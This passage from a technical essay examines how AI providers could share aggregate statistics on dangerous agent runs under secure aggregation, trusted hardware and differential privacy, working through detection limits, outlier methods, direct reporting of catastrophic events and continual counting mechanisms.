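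When only a few companies report, the number of companies that encountered a string may be more informative than the number of users who did. CANARIE, a network provider for Canadian research and education, already uses this idea against cyberattacks. It collects connection logs from participating institutions and looks for outside internet addresses that contacted several of them. Institutions are reluctant to share complete logs, which contain personal information and operational details unrelated to any attack.

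*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a way for institutions to find addresses that appear in at least a set number of their logs, without sharing the logs. If that threshold is two, each institution turns every address in its log into a point on a line through the origin. The line's slope depends on the address and on a secret key that the institutions share. If two institutions have seen the same address, their points lie on the same line, which almost never happens with different addresses. A central computer looks for these matches and notifies the institutions concerned, without learning the address. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines.

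The search took 170 seconds on data from 33 institutions with up to 144,045 addresses each, compared with several days for the previous best method. AI providers could use the same technique to find a server that agents from several companies had attacked. They would first have to exclude popular websites, which agents from every company visit for ordinary reasons. A dishonest company could also insert an address it had never seen to find out whether its rivals had seen it.

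### Labelling inside sealed hardware

The cryptographic methods add or compare data, but somebody has to label the runs first. Sealed hardware can both label the runs and add up the results. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user's device encrypts its data and attaches a policy stating which programs may process it. A key service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Inside the sealed hardware, one of Google's Gemma language models labels each upload. Another program then counts the labels, adds noise for differential privacy, and releases only the noisy counts to Google.

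People outside Google can check much of this because the code is open source. Anyone can compile it and compare its digital fingerprint with the one in a public log. Before uploading, the device checks that the key service's software and the policy are both in that log, so Google can't secretly give one user a different version.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) announced that Google was using the system in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones. The system sorted transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, using data only from people who had turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Google published an example of the results with an epsilon of 1, which means that one unit of data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance set by delta.

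The announcement calls this a user-level guarantee, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each person contributes one upload to the count. Someone who contributes ten gets weaker protection than the stated figure.

Google can also change what it counts by changing the model's instructions, without changing the policy on the device, because the differential privacy noise protects each upload whatever the question is. People who agreed to help improve a product might still object to a new question, even if the result exposed nobody's answer.

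Google's system is much smaller than a monitoring system for agents would have to be. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google runs a Gemma model with four billion parameters on ordinary processors, with up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. At that batch size, 100 million agent runs a day would fill about 1,000 batches, and many of the runs would be far longer than a voice memo.

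The hardware has weaknesses too. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chipmaker does not collude with the company running the system. Their system doesn't protect against side channels, where an attacker may infer what a program is processing from how long it takes or how it uses memory. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding such flaws. Their design adds up the data while it is still encrypted, even inside the sealed hardware, so that a flaw in the chip would not expose individual data. Google plans to use it to measure how well Android's SafetyCore detects unwanted content. But a server that never decrypts individual data can't run a language model on it, so the phone has to do the labelling.

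A shared classifier in sealed hardware would also make different companies' counts easier to compare, because it would apply the same definition to every run. If each company uses its own filter, the figures 4, 0 and 9 may reflect differences between the filters more than differences in misuse. However, companies would have to either send their customers' transcripts to a machine they don't control or let outsiders verify that they were all running the same classifier on their own machines.

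### What the total can reveal

An exact total can still expose the figures that went into it. Barnes and colleagues give the simplest case, a batch with only one measurement, so the sum is that measurement. A single event can also stand out in a large batch. If the daily count of attempts to make a pathogen is normally zero, everyone can infer from a count of one that a provider flagged an attempt, and the person who made the attempt may realize that the provider noticed.

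Each company can subtract its own figure from the total, so in the example the provider that reported 9 knows that the other two flagged 4 runs between them. If it and the provider that reported 0 share their figures, both know that the third reported 4. The total also roughly reveals a company's figure when that company dominates the market. And if a new company joins in March while the others' figures barely change, the difference between the February and March totals roughly reveals the new company's figure.

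Geoghegan and colleagues warn that an attacker can add many reports with known values and subtract them afterwards, leaving only a few real ones in the total. Requiring clients to prove who they are makes this harder. The protocol may therefore need some form of identity for the companies that report, even if it needs none for their users.

AI companies should not run the servers themselves. In the review record of the IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who was guiding the draft through review, considered a case in which the only clients submitting figures are the servers' own operators. If there were two companies, each could learn the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, even if both servers had followed the protocol. A company that ran a server would also have the secret used to check the proofs, so it could submit figures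 outside the allowed range.

Adding noise makes subtraction less precise. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add its own noise, so the protection holds even if the other server is dishonest. But hiding a whole company's contribution takes much more noise than hiding a single run. The noise needed to hide a company that might have reported anything from 0 to 9 would make a total of 13 almost useless.

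### Providers that report false figures

Prio's proofs can show that a figure is within the allowed range, but not that it is true. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a user who spends 30 seconds on a task and reports 60. An AI provider could likewise report 0 every day, and the servers would accept it.

A provider might underreport attacks to avoid regulation or bad publicity, and secure aggregation makes the lie harder to notice because the regulator sees only the total. If companies reported openly, the regulator might ask why one large provider had found no attacks while its rivals had found thousands.

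One remedy would be for each provider to give the regulator a cryptographic commitment to its figure. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the figure until the provider opens it, and the provider can't change the figure after committing to it. An auditor could later require the provider to open a few randomly chosen commitments, then compare the figures with the provider's records. The provider would also have to prove that each committed figure matched the shares it sent to the servers.

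Sealed hardware can show that the agreed classifier processed the runs it received and that nobody altered the result. But a provider could still leave out runs it didn't want counted.

### Confidentiality between competitors

Secure aggregation protects users most when their own devices send the reports. In Firefox, for example, neither server sees what any one browser reported. An AI provider that adds up its own customers' runs has usually processed their text already, so splitting the result into shares does not hide that text from the provider. Secure aggregation would still give users some protection if a provider's figure was so small that it pointed to one of them, but adding noise would protect them more reliably.

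The companies benefit most in the three-company example. Each can hide its figure from its competitors, and from a government that might treat a high count as evidence of poor safeguards when it came from a better filter. This could persuade more companies to join a voluntary scheme.

A government that can compel companies to report may not need this cryptography. A statistics office could collect the three figures under a legal duty of confidentiality and publish only the total, much as the UK's Office for National Statistics works with data from payment companies. Its staff could also ask a company about a figure that looked wrong. Secure aggregation is more useful when the companies don't trust any one office with their figures, for example because they are based in rival countries.

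## Statistical noise and rare dangerous events

An exact total can expose a single event, such as the only attempt to make a pathogen on a given day. Differential privacy adds noise that hides a dangerous agent run as well as a harmless one, so a government that sees only the protected count has almost no chance of noticing a single attempt. It is much more likely to notice when ten different people make one attempt each.

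### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For now, suppose that each record is one agent run, which D contains and D′ lacks. A program M reads the dataset and publishes a result that depends partly on chance. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the formal definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

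P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where P means probability and e is about 2.718. The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. This is the source of the factor of about 2.7 for an epsilon of 1.

In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a guide to the privacy protection of the 2020 United States census, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) warn that people often misread delta. A program that publishes the entire dataset with probability delta, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition of differential privacy even with an epsilon of zero. Experts therefore often recommend a delta much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, although most programs in practical use cannot fail this badly.

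The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to protect a count, needs no delta at all. It works in three steps:

1. Find the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. For a count of runs, this is 1.
2. Divide the sensitivity by epsilon to get the scale of the noise, *b*.
3. Draw a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (1/2*b*) × e^(−|*x*|/*b*), and add it to the true count.

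The noise's probability density is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance *b* from zero. One extra run shifts the curve by 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*), or e^ε. When ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and exceeds any positive number *x* with probability ½e^(−*x*).

The guarantee doesn't stop anyone from learning about people in general. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a study from 1952 to 1972 that linked smoking to cancer. An insurer can use its results to infer that a smoker born in 1985 has a higher risk of cancer, but the study can't have exposed that smoker's data because it ended before they were born. Similarly, a government may learn from protected statistics that criminals increasingly use agents for fraud. The guarantee limits only what the government can learn from the inclusion of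 any one run in the data.

### The limit on detecting one run

An alarm is a rule that goes off for some published results and not for others. Let S be the set of results that trigger it, and let D contain a single dangerous run that D′ lacks. The probability of a result in S is then the detection power when the data is D, and the false alarm rate when it is D′. Putting these names into the definition gives

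detection power ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ.

Suppose that epsilon is 1, delta is negligible and the government accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Its chance of detecting a single dangerous run is then at most 0.27%. An alarm is also weak evidence, because it raises the odds of an attack by a factor of at most 2.7. An official who thought the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm should think it is at most about 1 in 370 afterwards.

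Better software cannot get around this limit. Kairouz and colleagues proved that a program is differentially private if and only if every test on its output satisfies this limit and a matching one on missed detections. If any analysis of the published figures caught single runs more often than the limit allows, the figures would not have the promised level of privacy.

A larger epsilon relaxes the limit. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Kifer and colleagues calculate a maximum detection power of 2.7% for an epsilon of 1, 7.4% for 2, and 55% for 4. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which concerns statistics on businesses, reverses the calculation to find the smallest epsilon that permits a chosen power and false alarm rate. Catching one run half the time with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would require an epsilon of at least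 ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2.

At that level, one harmless run could also change the probability of some result by a factor of 500. The noise hides an attacker and a patient asking about a rare disease equally, so anything that makes the attacker visible also exposes the patient.

Some official statistics are published with guarantees this weak. For the 2020 census redistricting data, Kifer and colleagues estimate that someone who already knew everyone else's responses could detect a change in one person's record up to 49% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But they would have to combine the noisy answers to millions of queries, and any one of those answers would reveal much less.

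### Ten people instead of one

The limit weakens quickly as more people take part, because each extra record allows another factor of e^ε. For ten records at an epsilon of 1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Multiplying that by a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives an upper bound of about 22 on the probability of detection. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the definition no longer restricts detection.

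Suppose Laplace noise is added to the count for a category that a government has defined in advance. The normal count is zero, and every label is correct. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the alarm threshold must satisfy ½e^(−*t*) = 0.001, which gives *t* ≈ 6.2. If one person makes an attempt, the noise must exceed 5.2 to trigger the alarm, which happens 0.27% of the time, exactly the theoretical maximum. If ten people make one attempt each, the alarm fails only when the noise is below −3.8, so the government detects the attempts about 99% of the time.

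Differential privacy doesn't hide every rare category. A count of ten runs among 100 million is still large compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4. Classifier errors are a much larger obstacle, since false flags varied by 316 a day in the earlier example with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

For common activities, noise mostly increases the amount of data needed, but more data does not help with an attack that happens once. *The Test of Tests* (2023) describes a general way to make an ordinary statistical test differentially private. At an epsilon of 1, the private version needs at most five times as much data to keep 80% power at a false alarm rate of 5%.

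### Many categories and unknown categories

A government would probably watch many categories, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If it checks 1,000 categories every day, it performs 365,000 tests a year. To get only one false alarm a year, it has to raise the threshold to about 12.1. The ten people who were almost certain to trigger the alarm at the lower threshold would then trigger it only 6% of the time.

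Publishing a category that nobody defined in advance reveals that at least one run belongs to it, even if the count beside it is noisy. For example, clustering might find a new group of runs that use a particular laboratory robot to make a toxin, and the group's description alone would reveal that such a run exists. One solution is to add noise to the count and publish the category only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold high enough that a category with just one contributor almost never passes.

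The permitted chance of that is delta (δ). With Laplace noise and an epsilon of 1, the threshold is 1 + ln(1/(2δ)), so a delta of one in a million gives a threshold of about 14.1. The table compares the three situations, assuming that each person contributes one run and each run belongs to one category.

| People who contribute a run | One known category, tested once | 1,000 known categories, tested daily | New category that must pass selection |
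|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 99% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 79% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Reliable detection requires roughly twice as many people in the harder situations as it does for one known category. That increase is modest for detecting a surge, but serious if five people could cause a catastrophe. The figures are also based on treating each day as new data. If daily reports keep covering the same people, the total epsilon grows unless the noise also increases.

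### Local noise

In the method described so far, one program adds noise once, after computing the total. Statisticians call this central noise. With local noise, each user's device randomises its own report before sending it, so the user doesn't have to trust anyone else with the true answer.

Suppose 100 million devices each answer whether their user's agent did something dangerous that day. At an epsilon of 1, each device can tell the truth with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and otherwise give the opposite answer. If nobody did anything dangerous, about 27 million devices still answer yes. A statistician can subtract the expected number of false answers, but the actual number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 4,400. Because devices sometimes answer falsely, each device with a true yes raises the expected count by only about 0.46, and scaling up the estimate to correct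 for this raises its standard deviation to about 9,600.

With central noise, the standard deviation of the noise would be 1.4. A government using local noise would need about 52,000 people to take part in an attack on the same day to detect it 99% of the time at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and it couldn't distinguish an attack by ten people from noise.

AI monitoring rarely needs local noise, because the provider has usually already processed the run's text. Where it hasn't, the sealed hardware or independent servers described in the previous section can add central noise without showing anyone the exact total.

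### What counts as one record

The examples so far protect one run at a time, much as Google's system protects one upload at a time. This does little to hide a pattern across many runs, such as a year of daily questions about an illness, because the permitted factor of e^ε compounds with each run.

The unit of privacy is whatever the guarantee treats as one record. If the unit is a user, D and D′ differ in everything that user did. One user could change a count by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would always hide the change. The usual solution is a contribution limit, which caps how much each user can add to the count.

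If each user's contribution to the count is limited to one, a user who makes 10,000 dangerous runs adds only 1, and the government notices at most 0.27% of the time.

Suppose one person makes 1,000 dangerous runs a day for ten days, and the government receives a single total for the whole period. Each unit of privacy can add at most 1, epsilon is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0.1%:

| Unit of privacy | What the guarantee hides | How much the 10,000 runs add | Chance of an alarm |
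|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Whether a particular run took place | 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| One user's day | Everything a user did on one day | 10 | 99% |
| One user | Everything a user did in the ten days | 1 | 0.27% |
| One organisation | Everything all its users did in the ten days | 1 | 0.27% |

Raising the limit doesn't help catch this person. If each user can add 10, the noise has to be ten times as large, and the chance of an alarm is still 0.27%. The larger noise also makes other attacks harder to detect. Ten people who make one dangerous run each still add only 10 in total, so the chance of detecting them falls from 99% to 0.27%.

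A government that wants early warning therefore benefits from a small privacy unit, while users benefit from a large one. A possible compromise is to protect each day of a user's activity. This would hide a sensitive afternoon and still reveal an attacker who persisted for ten days, but it would not reliably hide a year of conversations about an illness.

### Outliers

A government might prefer to look for runs that resemble no others, in case a new danger fits no known category. Okada, Fukuchi and colleagues (2015) call outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" in *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers*. Outlier detection aims to find the few records that stand out, while differential privacy must conceal whether any particular record is in the dataset.

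*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) quantifies the conflict between differential privacy and identifying individual anomalies. Suppose a differentially private program answers whether a particular record is an anomaly, and adding one record to the data changes the correct answer from no to yes. In at least one of the two cases, the program must give the wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% when ε is 1. An error rate that high would make the answers useless to a government with 100 million runs to check.

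Okada and colleagues therefore count outliers instead of identifying them, and look for the combinations of attributes in which outliers are most common. This count needs more noise than an ordinary one, because changing one run can change whether other runs are outliers. Suppose a run is an outlier if fewer than three others lie within a certain distance of it. Suppose also that two groups of three nearly identical runs lie on opposite sides of a seventh run, each within that distance of the seventh run but not of the other group. None of the seven is an outlier. If the seventh run were instead far from both groups, all seven would be outliers.

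One record can change the count by seven, so simple Laplace noise would have to be seven times as large. The worst case grows exponentially with the number of attributes that describe each run. Okada and colleagues instead fit the noise to the sensitivity of the actual data, which usually adds less noise but requires a delta above zero. A government could use their method to learn that strange activity is increasing, but not to identify a strange run.

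### Guarantees that exclude some people

In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) keep a strong privacy guarantee for most people, the protected, and weaken it for targets, such as terrorists. An agency starts from a known target and investigates their contacts, then the contacts of any new targets. When it runs out of leads, it ranks everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets, adding Laplace noise to the ranking. The resulting list of targets reveals little about any protected person's contacts, although the agency may have investigated that person.

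In tests on a network of 235,710 film actors, with artificially chosen targets, the private search found almost as many targets as an ordinary search when most targets belonged to one large connected group. It fell further behind when the groups were smaller. It would be of little use for finding a lone attacker with no links to anyone already known.

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) uses a written policy to decide which records are sensitive, and protects only those. Publishing all the others can expose the sensitive ones. If a building's tracking system shows everyone's location except in the smokers' lounge, and Bob is missing, he is probably in the lounge. To prevent this, the method also withholds some non-sensitive records at random. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the probability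 of withholding each one as e^(−ε), which is 37% when ε is 1.

For agents, the policy could protect harmless runs but not dangerous ones. If the classification were perfect, the system could report 63% of single dangerous runs without any false alarms, compared with 0.27% under ordinary differential privacy. Leaving the other 37% unreported would stop an observer from concluding that a user with no report must have done something harmless. Few people need to hide that their runs were harmless, so a government could reasonably drop this protection and report every dangerous run.

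Both methods need a definition of the target group that doesn't depend on the rest of the data. Sensitive privacy, which Asif and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the data to define this group. It fully protects every record that is normal or would become normal if a small number of records, *k*, were added or removed. Beyond that point, more unusual records get less protection.

For example, suppose a pattern of activity is anomalous if it appears in at most three runs, and *k* is 2. A pattern that appears twice gets full protection, because two more runs would make it normal, but a pattern that appears only once does not. This would help a government find a unique attack, but it would also expose the only user who manages a rare disease with an agent. Unusual people may need privacy most, and *Achieving differential privacy for k-nearest neighbors based outlier detection by data partitioning*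 (Rauch, Olatunji and Khosla, 2021) mentions earlier work by Lui and Pass that instead gives outliers more protection than everyone else.

Rauch and colleagues separate the data used to learn what is normal from the data they test. They divide a reference set of ordinary records into cells, add Laplace noise to the count in each cell, and score new records by their distance from the occupied cells. This method gives full differential privacy to the reference records but none to the new ones. An AI provider could use it to share a model of normal activity with other companies without exposing the customers whose records the model is based on.

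Naming an outlier can also expose the people it is compared with. Shafieinejad, Kerschbaum and Ilyas (2021), in *PCOR*, consider a data owner who reports that someone's salary is unusual among chief executives and lawyers in Ottawa's diplomatic district. If only one chief executive lives there, the explanation reveals that the chief executive is in the data. They choose the comparison group partly at random to protect its other members, and they assume that the data owner is allowed to name the outlier.

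These methods are harder to apply when a company sends its data to an outside analyst to look for anomalies, because the company doesn't know beforehand which records are harmless (Mohammady, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In the approach described in *DPOAD*, the company first sends heavily protected samples. The analyst uses these to estimate what normal data looks like, and the company then adjusts the noise so that likely anomalies stand out.

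Each guarantee gives somebody the power to decide who loses protection:

| Method | Who loses some or all protection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | Members of the target group | Whoever defines the group and investigates people |
| Doudalis and colleagues | People whose records the policy calls non-sensitive | Author of the policy |
| Asif and colleagues | People with very unusual records | Whoever defines similarity and sets *k* |
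| Rauch and colleagues | Everyone whose record is tested later | Whoever selects the reference data |
| Shafieinejad and colleagues | The person named as an outlier | Data owner |
| Mohammady and colleagues | People whose records look anomalous | Data owner, relying on an outside analyst's estimates |

A privacy guarantee can provide no protection under some definitions of "normal". Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou (2021), in *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy*, note that if the definition excludes every record, a program that always publishes the exact answer satisfies sensitive privacy. A provider that announced an epsilon of 1 under such a guarantee would tell its users very little unless it also published the definition.

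### Reporting catastrophic events singly

A supporter of aggregate telemetry can reply that nobody should use a noisy count to look for an attempt to develop a pathogen, because the classifier has already processed the run. If the run is flagged as catastrophic, the provider could report it directly and reserve differential privacy for everything else. American law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material directly.

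This would remove the detection limit. In the earlier example, the chance of reporting a dangerous run would depend on the classifier's 99% detection rate instead of the 0.27% that noise allows. Kearns and colleagues also show that the exclusion need not weaken the formal guarantee for protected people. If an agency checks every person separately and publishes only the targets, the list does not depend on protected people's private data, so their epsilon is zero. They object that checking everyone is expensive and may be indefensible, but a provider that runs a classifier on all its traffic has already accepted both drawbacks.

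The figure of zero is correct only if the check makes no mistakes. A provider knows only that its classifier flagged a run, not whether the run is dangerous. Even with the very accurate second reviewer from the earlier example, 100 harmless runs out of 100 million would be reported each day. If those mistakes fell at random, each harmless run would have a one-in-a-million chance of full exposure. This is equivalent to a delta of one in a million, whereas the usual recommendation for 100 million records is a delta much smaller than one in 100 million.

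The mistakes would also be concentrated on users whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden category. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might be reported every week, which would leave it almost no privacy protection. Asif and colleagues defend weaker protection for anomalies partly by noting that European data protection law allows people to lose privacy over illegal activity, but the laboratory would lose its privacy before anyone had established that it had done anything illegal.

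Individual reporting is better for events that could kill many people, because the protected count would almost certainly miss them. The category of such events would have to be narrow, and someone other than the provider and the agency receiving the reports should approve any additions to it. Otherwise, officials could gradually extend it from pathogens to ordinary crime and then to protest. The provider could also remove the user's name from the first report and withhold the link to the account until a reviewer confirmed the danger.

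The published statistics could still include the reported run, with the usual noise, so that neither the public nor the attacker would learn from them that the provider had noticed it. But the agency that received the report would know, and no value of epsilon would limit what the agency learned about that user.

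## Publishing figures every day without using up the privacy budget

A government that wants early warning needs daily or even hourly figures. Each release about the same people reveals a little more about them, even if every release satisfies differential privacy by itself. How fast this privacy loss grows depends mainly on the unit of privacy and what the government publishes.

### How the losses add up

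Composition is the rule for adding up privacy losses. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) state it in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*. If two programs have epsilons of ε₁ and ε₂, publishing both results has an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The privacy budget is the total epsilon that all releases about the same data may use.

If the unit of privacy is one agent run, the privacy loss from separate daily counts does not add up, because each run appears in only one day's count. A provider can publish 365 daily counts with an epsilon of 1 each, and the guarantee for any single run is still an epsilon of 1. Researchers call this event-level privacy.

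Under user-level privacy, which hides everything a person did, the losses do add up. Someone who uses an agent every day can appear in all 365 of a year's daily counts. For the total epsilon to stay at 1, each count can use only 1/365. Each day's Laplace noise then needs a scale of 365, which is a standard deviation of 516, even if each user can add no more than 1 to a day's count.

Under the weaker guarantee, an observer can detect habits. Suppose the observer knows what everyone else did and wants to know whether one person's agent deals with an illness every day. With noise of scale 1, a single day's count reveals little. But over a year, that person adds 365 to the sum of the counts, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 365), or about 27.

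The stronger guarantee makes attacks much harder to detect. As in the previous section, suppose the normal count is zero and every label is correct. The government accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm during the year and wants a 99% chance of detecting an attack. It can meet both targets with event-level privacy if at least about 12 people attack on the same day, but user-level privacy for the whole year raises that minimum to about 4,400.

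Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, reduces that number. It requires a delta above zero, but the noise grows only with the square root of the number of releases. With a delta of one in a billion, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 105, and the government could detect about 630 people.

Counting each person only once is more effective. Dwork (2010), in *Differential Privacy in New Settings*, observes that event-level privacy is enough to protect users if the counter records only one event per user. A provider could therefore count an account only on the first day of the year that a classifier flags it. The noise would have a scale of 1, and 12 newly flagged people would be enough for an alarm. But a known attacker who stopped in March and returned in October would not be counted again, and the provider would have to keep a record of which accounts it had already counted,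 so the system would still depend on account identity even though the published figures were anonymous.

### The binary tree mechanism

Some questions are about totals over long periods, such as how many runs have attacked hospitals since January. A provider can add up the noisy daily counts, but the noise adds up too. Dwork and colleagues, and independently Chan, Shi and Song (2010), proposed the binary tree mechanism, which adds up fewer noisy numbers.

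Suppose a classifier flags 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, 5, 1 and 2 runs on eight successive days. The mechanism computes counts for periods of four lengths:

- One day: 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, 5, 1, 2
- Two days: 4, 4, 7, 3
- Four days: 8, 10
- Eight days: 18

The mechanism adds noise to each of these 15 counts once and reuses the noisy counts afterwards. To get the total after day 7, it adds three noisy counts, for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7, instead of seven daily ones. Without noise, the total would be 8 + 7 + 1 = 16.

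In return, each number needs more noise. Every run appears in four counts, one of each length, so an epsilon of 1 requires noise of scale 4. On day 7, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √(3 × 2 × 4²), or 9.8. Adding seven separate daily counts, each with noise of scale 1, would give a standard deviation of √(7 × 2), or 3.7, so the tree is worse over eight days.

The tree does better over long periods because doubling the number of releases adds only one more level. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the least accurate running total, with an epsilon of 1 for each run:

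| Running totals published | Adding up noisy counts | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 daily totals | 4 | 10 |
| 365 daily totals | 27 | 36 to 40, depending on how the tree handles its top level |
| About a million one-minute totals (two years) | 1,450 | 130 |

The two methods perform equally well at about 1,000 releases, so a government that publishes daily does not need the plain tree for the first year or two.

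Google uses the tree in a system that updates statistics throughout the day. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (Zhang, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2023) compared this system with rerunning an ordinary private query on the growing dataset and dividing the budget among the runs. The test used artificial data with 10 million users and a million possible categories, and a total epsilon of 6. With 100 releases a day, the tree-based system found 28,338 categories and the repeated query found 435. With 1,000 releases a day, the tree-based system found 22,280 and the repeated query found none.

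A counter that runs for months also has to store data between releases, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. Dwork and colleagues designed their counter so that the stored data is itself differentially private. Their design protects people against one such intrusion, as well as against readers of the published totals.

### How accurate running totals can be

For 16 years, nobody knew whether a fundamentally better method than the tree existed, until two papers settled the question in 2026. In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved that with a delta of zero, the largest error among *n* running totals must grow at least in proportion to (log *n*)²/ε, which is the rate at which the tree's error grows. Between a thousand releases and a million, (log *n*)² increases fourfold, while the error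 from adding up noisy counts increases about 32-fold.

*Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proves matching limits for the average squared error as well, and for values of delta up to 1/4. Allowing a delta of at most 1/*n*, as experts usually recommend, reduces the error in running totals by no more than a constant factor. Both papers' limits apply even to a program that has the whole year's data before it publishes anything.

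The proofs describe an attack that would work if the errors were below the limit. Changing one entry in the record shifts every later total, so an attacker with totals that accurate could search through shorter and shorter periods to find where the shift began. This search would succeed more often than differential privacy allows.

These results leave room for constant-factor improvements, which can matter a great deal in practice. For example, the noise for the first seven days can be the noise for all eight days minus the noise for the last day, which takes two random numbers instead of three. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) uses numerical optimisation to choose which weighted sums should receive noise. For long streams, this method has about 1/25 of the plain tree's squared error, or a fifth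 of its standard deviation. By the paper's formula, which is only approximate for a stream as short as 365 days, the standard deviation would be about 7, compared with 27 from adding up noisy counts.

The 2026 limits concern totals since the beginning, so they have little bearing on a system that watches recent activity. A warning system might compare the last seven days with the seven before. If it adds up seven noisy daily counts with an epsilon of 1 each, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √14, or about 3.7, however long the system has been running. If a government wanted totals for every period of up to *w* days, the limits would apply with *w* in place of *n*, so they would be mild for short periods.

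The limits also describe the worst case, in which dangerous runs may be common. Bairaktari and colleagues cite an earlier method whose error, when events are rare, depends mainly on the number of events and only weakly on the number of releases. But they assume that each person causes at most one event. Protecting a user who can cause any number of events is much harder. In *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy*, Dong, Luo and Yi describe the accuracy guarantees of the original user-level methods as weak.

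A provider can also make recent totals more accurate by summing noisy daily counts instead of adding fresh noise to each total. *Differentially-private Continual Releases against Dynamic Databases* (2023) gives the example of researchers who repeatedly ask how many people tested positive for a disease in the last 14 days. If they ask every day, each case is counted in 14 overlapping totals. Adding fresh noise to each total would require a noise scale of 14 to keep epsilon at 1 for each case, which means a standard deviation of about 20. If the provider sums 14 noisy daily counts instead, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 5.3.

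### Spending the budget on alarms

A government may not need a number every day if all it wants to know is whether something is wrong. The sparse vector technique answers only that question, and it spends its budget mainly on alarms:

1. At the start of the year, the software adds noise to the alarm threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. Each day, it adds fresh noise to the count and compares the result with the secret threshold.
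3. If the noisy count is lower, it publishes "no alarm" and continues with the same threshold.
4. If the noisy count is higher, it publishes "alarm" and stops. To continue, it needs a new threshold and more budget.

Together, the "no alarm" answers use a single share of the privacy budget, however many there are. A user who adds at most 1 to each day's count could make some of those answers less likely, but raising the secret threshold by 1 would cancel the effect on all of them at once. The noise in the threshold therefore hides the user on every day without an alarm, and only the alarm uses more of the budget.

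With a total epsilon of 1, half for the threshold and half for the daily comparisons, both kinds of noise have a scale of 2. To keep the chance of a false alarm during the year at 5%, the threshold has to be about 18. The table compares this with the other methods that protect a user's whole year:

| Method | What the government sees | People needed on one day for a 99% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
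| Laplace noise | 365 daily counts | 4,400 |
| Gaussian noise, delta of one in a billion | 365 daily counts | 630 |
| Counting each user once | 365 counts of newly flagged users | 12 who are new |
| Sparse vector technique | "Alarm" or "no alarm", up to the first alarm | 29 |

The sparse vector technique is by far the best of these for noticing returning attackers, but it doesn't tell the government how large the attack is or whether activity had been rising beforehand. Publishing the count as well uses more of the privacy budget. The government must also decide in advance how many alarms to allow. Dividing the same budget among ten alarms makes the noise ten times as large, so it would take almost 300 people to set off each one.

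In 2010, Dwork and colleagues used a related idea to convert programs that produce a single answer into programs that keep producing answers. The accuracy depends on how often the answer changes substantially. Both approaches suit a category whose figure changes little for most of the year, but they lose much of their advantage when it changes every week.

### Guarantees that cover a limited period

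A fixed budget for a user's lifetime eventually runs out. A permanent warning system therefore has to stop, add more and more noise, or limit the period its guarantee covers.

Under *w*-event privacy, the total epsilon over any *w* consecutive releases cannot exceed a set limit. With a 30-day window and a limit of 1, a provider could use an epsilon of 1/30 every day. This requires noise of scale 30, instead of the 365 needed to spread the same budget over a year. Each day's budget becomes available again once that day leaves the window. But it takes 13 windows to cover a year, so the total privacy loss for someone active all year could reach 13.

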